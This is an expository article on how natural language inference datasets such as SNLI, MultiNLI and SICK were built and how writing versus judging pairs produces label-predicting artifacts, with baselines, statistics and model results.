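# Written or judged: how the way natural language inference datasets are made shapes their artifacts

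## The task and the two ways of making its data

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or possibly either (neutral). Older work calls the task recognising textual entailment, and some datasets use only two labels, entailed and not entailed.

*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) includes an example from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The premise is "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". The hypothesis "A woman is on the phone" follows from it. "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral, since the premise does not specify whose dog it is or what she will do with it. "A woman is sleeping" is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same woman.

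Datasets differ on how certain an entailment has to be. Under the Hebrew annotation guidelines in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), a paraphrase counts as entailment however different its wording, but a detail that merely sounds likely is neutral. The first of the PASCAL challenges, the shared evaluations that made the task popular, was more lenient. Its guidelines, which Poliak quotes, accepted a hypothesis when the inference was very probable but not completely certain. The same pair could therefore have different labels in two datasets without an annotation error in either.

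Researchers use NLI data to test models, to prepare them for other tasks, and to train components of larger systems. Testing was the original purpose, because researchers thought that translation, question answering and information extraction all require inference. NLI is now used much less for testing. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) noted that release papers for large language models hardly ever report an NLI score, but argued that the tests were still informative.

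Entailment models now also serve as components in tools that help to catch hallucinations, which are statements in generated text that the source does not support. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) split a generated text into single claims and use a compact entailment model to check each one against passages of the source. *HalluScan* (2026) includes a similar method, with the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis. The entailment model in that method was trained on MultiNLI, whose hypotheses crowd workers wrote to fit labels. Any quirks in that writing may therefore affect a tool that people use for something other than testing.

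### Elicited, judged and recast datasets

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) sorts NLI datasets by how they were made. In human-elicited datasets, of which SNLI is the leading example, people read a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit a label. In human-judged datasets, an automatic procedure formed the pairs and people only labelled them. The leading example is SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), whose makers altered existing sentences by rule.

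A recast dataset takes both its pairs and its labels from a dataset built for another task. Suppose the older dataset records that "they" refers to the dogs in "People raise dogs because they are obedient". A program can replace the pronoun with "dogs" to get an entailed hypothesis, and with "people" to get one that is not entailed. *Curriculum* (2022) describes the same method for reading comprehension. It joins a question about a football report to its answer to get "Mike Williams caught the touchdown for the fewest yard", then swaps in another player's name to get the false version.

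Some datasets mix the two procedures. For part of the Spanish corpus *InferES* (2022), people wrote true and false sentences from a premise, a rule paired those sentences with one another, and crowd workers labelled the pairs. In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, Zhang, Duh and colleagues (2016) asked people to judge hypotheses generated by programs, but one of the programs was trained on SNLI's entailed pairs, so elicited text indirectly shaped the judged text. Other people may also check the labels in an elicited dataset, which can correct the labels but doesn't change the wording.

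### Which comes first, the label or the pair

Writing and judging differ in whether the text or the label comes first. In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) propose that in language data generally, what exists first is typically the cause, and what someone produces from it is the effect. Data for the same task can be collected in either direction. To learn what writers intend, for example, researchers can ask them to state an intent before they write, or have other people annotate the intent of finished texts.

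In elicitation, a writer is given a premise and a label and writes a hypothesis to fit them. The hypothesis is then a draw from p(h | premise, label), the probability of a hypothesis h given that premise and label. Most NLI models learn p(label | premise, h), but Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) build a classifier around p(h | premise, label) in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*.

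A writer who has to produce a contradiction can choose among countless false sentences and will probably take one that comes easily, perhaps by adding a "not". If many writers do the same, the label acquires a vocabulary of its own. Where writers receive every label equally often, Bayes' rule gives

p(label | h) = p(h | label) / [sum of p(h | label′) over all labels],

with p(h | label) averaged over the premises. So whenever a wording is commoner under one label than under the others, the hypothesis alone carries information about the label.

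Writers also leave a lot out. Zhang and colleagues observed that people can agree on the plausibility of many inferences they would be unlikely to write. For instance, people can confirm that a dog is larger than a pencil, but hardly anyone would think to mention it. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated candidate inferences first and then asked people to judge them.

In judging, the pair is formed first, and its label is then drawn from p(label | premise, h). Nobody writes a sentence to fit a label, so writers' habits for each label cannot directly shape the text. The rule used to form the pairs can still introduce regularities, and some rule is hard to avoid. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* that sentences paired at random would mostly be neutral. Anyone who wants a fair number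 of entailments and contradictions therefore has to favour certain pairs.

Their main case is a set of question pairs from the website Quora, labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. The first sample contained too many duplicates, so the providers added non-duplicates, some of them pairs of "related questions". Any trait that distinguishes the added pairs therefore predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with meaning, such as how often a question occurs in the dataset.

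A rule that selects sentences without using labels can still create associations between the selected text and the labels, because the rule acts on the text and the labels depend on the text. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) selected similar sentences for annotators to label. They did not expect their selection features to create significant associations with the labels, because their methods played "no role in setting labels", but that reason does not quite rule such associations out.

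In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, a program produces the hypotheses before any pair is labeled. For half the pairs, it cuts words from the premise, so that "Two boys are kicking a red ball in the park" becomes "Two boys are kicking a ball". For the other half, it fetches another sentence about the same boys, such as "The boys go to the same school". Annotators then label every pair correctly, marking 450 of the shortened pairs as entailment but only 50 of the fetched ones. If counting shared words is enough to tell the halves apart, answering "entailment" for the first half and "not entailment" for the second gives the right label for 900 of the 1,000 pairs.

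### Artifacts

The shared words in this example are an artifact, a regularity in a dataset that predicts the label without the inference the task is meant to test. They are a pair artifact because the regularity shows only when one compares the two texts. The usual measure is word overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, which is 1.0 for the shortened sentence above. Vania and colleagues divide the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, which gives 0.6 for the same pair, so figures from the two definitions are not comparable.

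A hypothesis artifact is visible in the hypothesis alone. Suppose writers often use "nobody" to write contradictions, and 45 of the 50 hypotheses containing the word are labeled contradiction. Then p(contradiction | "nobody") is 45/50, or 0.9, and Poliak and colleagues would call "nobody" a give-away word.

Either procedure can produce either kind of artifact. A program that inserts "not" into sentences can leave a hypothesis artifact in judged data, and writers who shorten the premise whenever they need an entailment can leave a pair artifact in elicited data.

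An example can contribute to an artifact and still be correctly labelled. "Nobody is kicking a ball" does contradict the premise about the two boys, but the dataset has too few pairs in which such a sentence has another label, as when "The pitch is empty" entails "Nobody is playing on the pitch". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes artifacts as "a problem with the sample distribution". Checking examples one at a time will not reveal the problem, and deleting the suspicious ones may not fix it. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

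More data from the same source will not help either. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simple model of a biased author. Suppose there are two labels, and in a fair pool half the examples with a certain word carry each label. The author draws examples from the pool and, when one has both the word and the second label, rejects it with probability r and draws again. Among the remaining examples with the word, the expected share with the first label is 1/(2 − r). That is one half when r is 0 and two thirds when r is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as r does. The expected share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger sample only makes the skew easier to detect.

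People could disagree about whether every such correlation is a fault. Contradicting people is one of the main uses of negation, so some link between "not" and contradiction is natural. Potts grants this in *Natural Language Inference*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, but still calls the link an artifact, because one could build a dataset in which negation went with the other labels without confusing people.

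Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, that no single feature should carry any information about the label in a test of language understanding. They accept that such features are useful when the goal is only to classify texts of a given kind accurately. The objection to artifacts is therefore strongest when a dataset is used to test inference or to train models for use on other data.

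### Baselines and transfer

A hypothesis-only model is a classifier trained and tested on hypotheses without their premises. Poliak and colleagues propose it as a check because, in their view, interesting inference should depend on both texts. If the model does well, the hypotheses carry information about the label. That information need not be an artifact of wording, since background knowledge is enough to accept "Paris is the capital of France" whatever the premise. A poor result does not rule out artifacts, because the model cannot compare the two texts and so cannot measure their overlap.

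Whether a model does well depends on the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. This baseline is about 33% when three labels are equally common, and 70% when 70% of the pairs are neutral. A hypothesis-only model has therefore learned very little if it scores 72% on the unbalanced data, but a lot if it scores 60% on the balanced data.

Writers can supply one hypothesis per label for every premise, which balances an elicited dataset by design. Automatically formed pairs have no labels until annotators judge them, so their balance depends on the annotators' decisions. For comparing the two procedures, the gain over the majority baseline is therefore a better guide than raw accuracy, but it is still imperfect because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement.

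Another way to find out what a model has learned is to test its transfer, meaning how well it does on a dataset or task it wasn't trained on. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) use a toy language of three letters to show how artifacts can hurt transfer. A premise is either *a* or *b*, and it entails a hypothesis if the two begin with the same letter. If a *c* is added to the end of every entailed hypothesis in the training data, a model can label all of it correctly by looking for the *c*, without comparing first letters. On clean data, where the *c* never occurs and half the pairs are entailed, a model that relies on the *c* will label every pair "not entailed" and be right half the time.

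Transfer results are harder to interpret with real datasets. Transfer can fail because the topics differ or because one dataset has a stricter standard for entailment, and it can succeed because both datasets share an artifact. Each case therefore has to be judged on both kinds of evidence. Does having people judge pairs instead of writing hypotheses leave fewer clues to the label, or mainly clues that a hypothesis-only model cannot detect? Which kind of data produces models that do better on other datasets?

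## SNLI and MultiNLI: writers given a label

SNLI and MultiNLI, the two best-known human-elicited datasets, together contain about a million pairs. Their creators published the instructions given to the writers, so later researchers could compare them with the clues in the hypotheses.

### Why the makers chose writing

Before SNLI, NLI datasets with reliable labels were too small to train neural networks. The sets from the textual entailment challenges had fewer than a thousand examples each, and SICK had 4,500 for training. One collection had millions of pairs, but its labels were generated by a program and were noisy. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) also objected in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* that SICK's partly automatic construction had put spurious patterns into the data. They expected people who wrote freely to produce richer examples than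 programs that edited existing sentences.

Their other complaint was about sentences that may or may not describe the same event. Suppose one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both describe the same sinking, but neutral if they describe different ones. A dataset needs a single rule for such cases, and both obvious rules work badly. If annotators never assume a shared event, almost the only contradictions left are between broad general claims. If they always assume one, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event can't be both.

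The same difficulty arises with people and things. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" refers to New York.

Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by tying both sentences to one photograph. A worker who reads "A dog is lying in the grass" can assume the dog is the most prominent thing in the picture and contradict the caption by describing the same dog differently. This greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it, and it also changes what the premise means. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes the result as a local closed-world assumption, under which readers treat the caption as a full account of the people, objects and actions that matter in the scene.

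Annotators who judge ready-made pairs, rather than writing sentences to fit a label, can also be told that both sentences describe the same photographed scene. The main argument for writing was therefore the size and variety of the data it could produce.

### How workers wrote and checked the pairs

The premises of SNLI come from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photographs, which other crowd workers had written earlier. On the platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, a worker saw one caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions. One had to be "definitely a true description of the photo", one had to be possibly true, and one definitely false. The instructions gave an example of each for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

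- "There are animals outdoors" (entailment)
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral)
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction)

About 2,500 workers took part. Their FAQ page included an instruction not to reuse one sentence for many captions, which a few had done. The dataset has 570,152 pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. The hypotheses are short, averaging 8.3 words against 14.1 for the premises.

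Bowman and colleagues then had other workers check about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole development and test sets. Four people labeled each pair without seeing the writer's label, making five labels in all, and any label with at least three votes became the gold label. About 98% of these pairs got a gold label, and for 58.3% all five labels agreed. The gold label matched the writer's in 91.2% of cases. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was lowest for neutral pairs at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. Most of the labels are therefore sound, and wrong labels cannot be the main source of the clues that researchers later found.

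MultiNLI applies the method to a wider range of English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that photo captions rarely involve time, belief or possibility, and that the best models were already within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. They took premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. A worker read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event in it, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. The instructions had five versions, worded slightly differently by genre, each with examples suited to the genre.

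The 387 workers produced about 433,000 pairs. Only five of the ten genres occur in the training data, so there is a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" test set from the other five. The results of the checks were almost the same as for SNLI, with unanimous labels for 58.2% of pairs and a gold label that matched the writer's for 92.6%.

### What the hypotheses give away

Three years after SNLI appeared, Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model on each dataset using fastText, a simple text classifier whose only inputs are the words and pairs of adjacent words in a text. On SNLI it reached 67.0%, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, where the baselines were 35.4% and 35.2%. The gain over the baseline was about 33 points on SNLI and 17 to 19 points on MultiNLI. Two other kinds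 of classifier gave similar results.

When writers use a word more often for one label than for the others, the word becomes a clue to that label. For example, if writers produce 100 hypotheses for each of the three labels and use "not" in 20% of the contradictions and 2% of the hypotheses for each other label, then 24 hypotheses contain "not", and 20 of those (83%) are contradictions.

This is a strong clue, but it covers only 8% of the data. Among the 276 hypotheses without "not", 98 are entailments, 98 are neutral and 80 are contradictions. Someone who knew no other clue could get 98 of them right by always answering "neutral". Adding the 20 correct answers from the hypotheses with "not" gives 118 out of 300, or 39%, only six points above the baseline. A classifier that scores 67% must be using many clues.

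To find the words behind the scores, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))].

The value is zero if the word is equally common under every label, and positive if the word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. For "not" and contradiction in the example, the fraction is (20/300) / (24/300 × 1/3), or 2.5, and its natural logarithm is about 0.92.

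Raw PMI gives too much weight to rare words. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has a fraction of 3, the highest possible with three balanced labels. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each count. This lowers the rare word's fraction to about 1.02, while the fraction for a word that occurs 2,000, 200 and 200 times under the three labels only drops from 2.5 to 2.33.

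The highest-scoring words suggest that writers produced entailments by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach, and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they seem to have added plausible details that the premise leaves open, using adjectives like "tall" and "sad", superlatives like "favorite", and reasons introduced by "because". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* also associates neutral hypotheses with phrases about intentions and outcomes, such as "waiting for" and "is winning".

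Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and the phrase "nobody is" occurs in SNLI only in contradictions. Other common words are "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

None of these words is common, though. Of the five words most typical of contradiction in each dataset, the most frequent occurs in 3.2% of contradictions in SNLI and 7.6% in MultiNLI. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that workers used many different shortcuts.

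Some of the shortcuts may come from the instructions. In the example about two dogs, the entailed sentence contains "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number of dogs, and the neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving other workers a different example. The example also cannot explain why negation became one of the clearest signs of contradiction, because its contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", contains no negation.

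The length of a hypothesis is another clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Writers can make a hypothesis neutral by adding a detail, which lengthens it, and an easy way to write an entailed one is to cut words from the premise.

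Writers who make an entailed hypothesis by cutting words from the premise also leave a pair artifact. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones, and Gururangan and colleagues saw a similar trend in MultiNLI. Hypothesis-only scores can't detect this overlap, so they understate how much the writers' choices reveal about the label. *UNMASK* (2026) searched MultiNLI automatically for shortcuts and listed ten. The three based on shared words pointed to entailment and had the largest effects on model predictions, at 11 to 15 percentage points. Negation in the hypothesis pointed to contradiction, and a hypothesis much longer than its premise pointed to neutral.

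MultiNLI's hypotheses reveal less about their labels than SNLI's do, but these figures can't show which change made the difference, because the genres, premise lengths, task wording and workers all changed at once.

### Stereotypes

Writers who imagine details may also fall back on stereotypes. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, looked for these in SNLI by computing PMI between premise words and hypothesis words. They wanted to separate biases already in the captions from biases the writing task introduced. The workers never saw the photographs, so any detail a hypothesis adds to its caption came from the worker.

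The clearest patterns concerned gender. Hypotheses were unusually likely to contain "gossip" or "husbands" when the premise mentioned women, and "workers" or "engineers" when it mentioned men. These associations remained significant after a correction for the large number of word pairs tested. Some hypotheses were openly hostile. Asked to write a sentence that might be true given a caption about Muslim worshipers marching towards Mecca, one worker wrote that they were terrorists.

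Gender stereotypes appeared under all three labels but looked strongest under neutral. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking for something that might be true limits writers least and so may encourage stereotyped answers. A neutral label does not endorse the hypothesis, but they still expect such associations to lead many models to overgeneralize. They did not compare these results with judged data, where stereotypes could still enter through the source sentences.

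### Easy and Hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues next asked how much the clues had helped the leading models of the time. They classed each test item as Easy if their hypothesis-only model had labeled it correctly and Hard if not. They then trained three models on the full training data, premises included, and scored them separately on the Easy and Hard items. The models were the Decomposable Attention Model (DAM), the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN).

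| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Every model did at least 20 points worse on the Hard items, and results on the mismatched test set were similar. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that these models relied heavily on artifacts and were worse at recognizing entailment than researchers had thought.

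The gap is real, but it does not directly measure how much models rely on artifacts. Hard items are those the hypothesis-only fastText classifier got wrong, so they include many hypotheses whose wording suggests the wrong label, and they may be difficult in other ways too. The gap is also larger on MultiNLI, even though its hypotheses reveal less about the label. Since the classifier got every Hard item wrong, a model that gets about 70% of them right in SNLI must be drawing a good deal of information from the premise.

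Gururangan and colleagues preferred balancing the telltale words across labels to training only on Hard items. Easy items also contain facts a model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

### Detecting weaker clues

A PMI ranking highlights words that are strongly associated with one label. Gardner and colleagues designed a test that also catches frequent words that are only weakly associated with a label. When their model of a biased author from the previous section is extended to three labels, with the same rejection rate r for both disfavored labels, the expected share of the favored label among examples with a given word is 1/(3 − 2r). The 83% in the "not" example corresponds to an r of 0.9.

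The test asks whether the data are compatible with an r of zero. If n examples contain a word and a share p̂ of them has a certain label, the statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share expected without bias, 1/3 for SNLI. Gardner and colleagues applied it to all 28,000 words in the dataset. With so many tests, some words would look suspicious by chance, so they used a strict correction that puts the threshold at a z of about 5.

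For "not" in the small example, p̂ is 0.83 and n is 24, which gives a z of 5.2, just enough to count. A word that appears with the contradiction label only 36% of the time has a PMI near zero and would never stand out in a ranking by PMI. But if it occurs 10,000 times, its z is 5.7.

Many SNLI words passed the threshold, including very ordinary ones. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, which fits the purpose clauses, and "there" had the highest for entailment, as in "There are animals outdoors".

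Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up these weaker preferences by giving single words to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI, either as a premise with an empty hypothesis or as a hypothesis with an empty premise. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher average probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. The researchers concede that such unnatural inputs may not reflect how the model treats the same words in full sentences.

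Their analysis also suggests why 2,500 workers did not average out each other's habits. Hiring more writers helps only when their biases differ, and an instruction that everyone reads is one source of shared bias.

Selecting examples after collection seems to reduce artifacts more. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a subset of SNLI that other researchers had picked out as ambiguous for a model during training than in a random sample of the same size. But they point out that, in extreme cases, filtering could remove nearly every example containing a word like "nobody".

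### Which correlations are faults

Gardner and colleagues count every link between a single word and a label as spurious, and three papers published in 2022 disagree in different ways. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish words that have nothing to do with the label from words that affect the label but do not determine it on their own. In their example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", but would not if "not" were removed.

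Joshi and colleagues express this with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word changes an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example with a different label gives it the label in question. For "not" and contradiction, necessity is high and sufficiency is low. For a director's name and a positive film review, both are low. A good model should therefore ignore the director's name but use "not" together with the rest of the text. Joshi and colleagues accept that in NLI data the link between negation and contradiction also comes from crowd workers' habit of negating the premise.

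Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a word can correlate with a label even if the writer isn't biased. He builds a small grammar for sentences about food, in which a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't" combines with an adjective such as "delicious" or "disappointing". Unless negation occurs in exactly half of the favorable sentences and half of the unfavorable ones, at least one of the two parts helps predict on its own whether the sentence is favorable. Real language is very unlikely to be this balanced. A high z therefore shows that a word and a label are correlated, but explaining why requires understanding the task and how people collected the data.

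Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question whether balancing can work at all. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorize the four phrases, and it may then wrongly call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, but a model can learn nothing from a dataset in which no combination of words predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky also distinguish "cat", which has no good reason to signal contradiction, from "not", which arguably does.

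These objections are reasons not to try to remove every correlation, but they are a weaker defense of SNLI, where the strength of a clue depended on choices that writers could have made differently. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "The dogs are not on a couch", so writers could have used negation in entailments too. They had little reason to, since "There are animals outdoors" is easier to think of. Nothing about the meaning of "cat", or about a sentence being twelve words long, should indicate the label.

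### Whether models rely on the clues

A model with access to both texts may not use a clue that exists in the data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Their hypothesis-only RoBERTa model scored 70% on SNLI, and the same kind of model with both texts scored 91%. They selected test items that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, kept the hypotheses, and rewrote the premises by hand so that a different label became correct.

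In one item, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl was walking an ox in a green field, so the pair was a contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carried her through the Sahara, so the pair became an entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would still label it a contradiction.

Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI items, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. The RoBERTa model given both texts, which was not trained on the edited items, got about 73% right overall. It scored 90% when a contradiction became an entailment, 42% when a neutral item became an entailment, and between 76% and 78% on the other four changes. A bag-of-words model given both texts got 16% right overall, so counting words was not enough to label the edited items correctly. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a strong hypothesis-only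 score is a warning that models might ignore the premise, but not evidence that they do.

The 42% deserves more attention than they give it. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often contain an added purpose or detail, and the model may have kept answering "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed the detail. This is a guess based on 50 items, because the published accuracies do not show which wrong answers the model gave.

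Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) also reached a more mixed conclusion in a larger follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They automatically replaced each premise with one from another, randomly chosen pair. Two unrelated sentences are almost always neutral, which they confirmed by hand on 50 pairs per dataset, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Across ten datasets, including MultiNLI, for four tasks, models trained on both texts sometimes relied on one of them, depending on the task and the data. But the test skips every pair the model first labelled neutral, so it cannot detect the weakness suggested by Srikanth and Rudinger's 42%.

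How researchers build a test for reliance on pair artifacts affects its results. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and tested it on pairs that share most of their words but are not entailments. It scored 93.6% on such pairs from MultiNLI itself, but 56.2% on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on word overlap. They point out that HANS also requires understanding constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so low scores on it don't only reflect reliance on shared words.

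Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, took 276 items from the Easy part of SNLI and 285 from the Hard part. They replaced every premise with "Something is happening." and compared the answers of a RoBERTa model trained for NLI with the original labels. The model matched 51.4% of the labels on the Easy items and 28.1% on the Hard ones. They interpreted the 23.3-point difference as a measure of how much the model relies on the hypothesis.

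That figure is probably somewhat too high. With such an empty premise, the correct answer is nearly always "neutral". The scores that Ignatev and colleagues report for each label imply that about 32% of the Easy items and 25% of the Hard ones were originally neutral. A model that always answered "neutral" would therefore show a difference of about 7 points without using any clues in the hypothesis. But RoBERTa scored 51.4% on the Easy items, far above 32%, so such clues must have determined many of its answers.

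With the real premises, the same model scored 98.9% on the Easy items and 83.1% on the Hard ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 96.3% and 85.6%. Better models have narrowed but not closed the gap that Gururangan and colleagues found. GPT-4o may have scored lower on the Hard items because it has picked up the same associations, or because those items are more ambiguous.

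Other researchers have tried to train models on SNLI without letting them learn the clues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) first trained a hypothesis-only model and then gave less weight to training examples on which it was confident. Each example's weight was roughly 1/c^1.5, where c is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label. (A product of experts normally multiplies two models' predictions during training, but this method only reweights the examples.) Accuracy fell slightly, from 89.30% to 89.10%, while the share of items on which the main model agreed with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

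Taken at face value, this is a substantial change, since even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. But Mathew gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.80% in the results table. The higher figure cannot come from the same test, because if one model is right on 57.7% of the items and the other on 89.10%, they must agree on at least 46.8%. The comparison of different weighting strengths is also a simulation. On 150 test items with negation and many shared words, the new method scored 82.7% and ordinary training 78.9%, a difference of about six items.

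## SICK: rewritten captions labelled by annotators

SICK, the leading human-judged dataset, appeared a year before SNLI and was also built from captions. *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* (Marelli, Menini and colleagues, 2014) introduced it to test models that represent each word as a vector summarizing which other words it occurs with, and that work out a sentence's meaning from those vectors. The sentences were therefore meant to depend on word choice, word order and negation, and as little as possible on names, dates or world knowledge.

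### From a caption to a labeled pair

The captions came from two collections, one describing photographs (Flickr 8K) and one describing short videos. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, in *Textual Inference*, follow one caption through the procedure. "The turtle followed the fish" first became "The turtle is following the fish", because the makers put the verbs into the progressive. This step also removed modal verbs and proper names, and turned fragments into full sentences. Rules then produced three new sentences:

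- one with a similar meaning, "The turtle is following the red fish"
- one with the opposite meaning, "The turtle isn't following the fish"
- one with the words scrambled, "The fish is following the turtle"

A native speaker removed odd and ungrammatical results, and the makers paired the simplified sentence with each of its rewrites. Crowd workers then labelled each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction in both directions, and the majority decided the label. The direction matters even for the "similar" sentence. If the turtle is following the red fish, it is following the fish, but the simplified caption doesn't entail the rewrite because it doesn't give the fish's color.

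The standard version of SICK has 9,927 pairs, of which 5,611 are neutral, 2,857 are entailments and 1,459 are contradictions. Some papers use a version with 9,840 pairs, built from only 6,076 different sentences.

Later papers describe SICK's rewriting differently. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, call the dataset "machine-constructed" and expect models trained on other NLI data to do worse on it for that reason. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, says hand-crafted rules produced its sentences, and Kalouli and colleagues call the changes semi-automatic. These descriptions are compatible if one separates the steps. Rules determined the kind of change, a person screened the results, and crowd workers labelled the pairs. "Machine-constructed" is misleading if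 it suggests that no person checked the sentences or judged the pairs.

SICK's workers judged relatedness and inference separately. Poliak and colleagues mistakenly write that workers rated how related the two sentences were and that these ratings were then converted into the three NLI labels. Relatedness ratings could not have produced the labels, because relatedness has no direction, while hundreds of SICK pairs have different inference labels depending on which sentence is the premise.

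### What the rules leave in the pairs

SICK was used in a 2014 shared task, and one entry shows how well simple features predict its labels. Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), in *Illinois-LH*, trained classifiers with different sets of features on 4,500 pairs and tested them on another 500. Their negation feature records only whether either sentence contains "not", "no" or "nobody". Their overlap feature is the ratio Vania and colleagues use, shared words divided by distinct words, computed after reducing words to their dictionary forms and dropping very common ones.

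For the turtle, the content words of the simplified caption are "turtle", "follow" and "fish". Adding either "red" or "not" gives an overlap of 3/4, so overlap cannot distinguish the similar sentence from the opposite one, but the negation feature can. The scrambled sentence has an overlap of 1 and is still not an entailment, so shared words do not guarantee entailment. But overlap helps to separate the close rewrites from SICK's pairs that share a topic but few words, such as "Two teams are competing in a football match" and "A player is throwing a football".

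The table gives the accuracy of several classifiers on all 500 pairs and on the pairs with each label. Always answering "neutral" would score about 56%.

| Features | All pairs | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only | 61.0% | 85.4% | 0.0% | 86.4% |
| Word overlap only | 65.0% | 82.9% | 63.8% | 0.0% |
| Overlap and hypernyms | 66.8% | 84.0% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| Overlap and antonyms | 71.0% | 83.6% | 82.6% | 0.0% |
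| All features | 84.2% | 86.5% | 83.3% | 77.0% |

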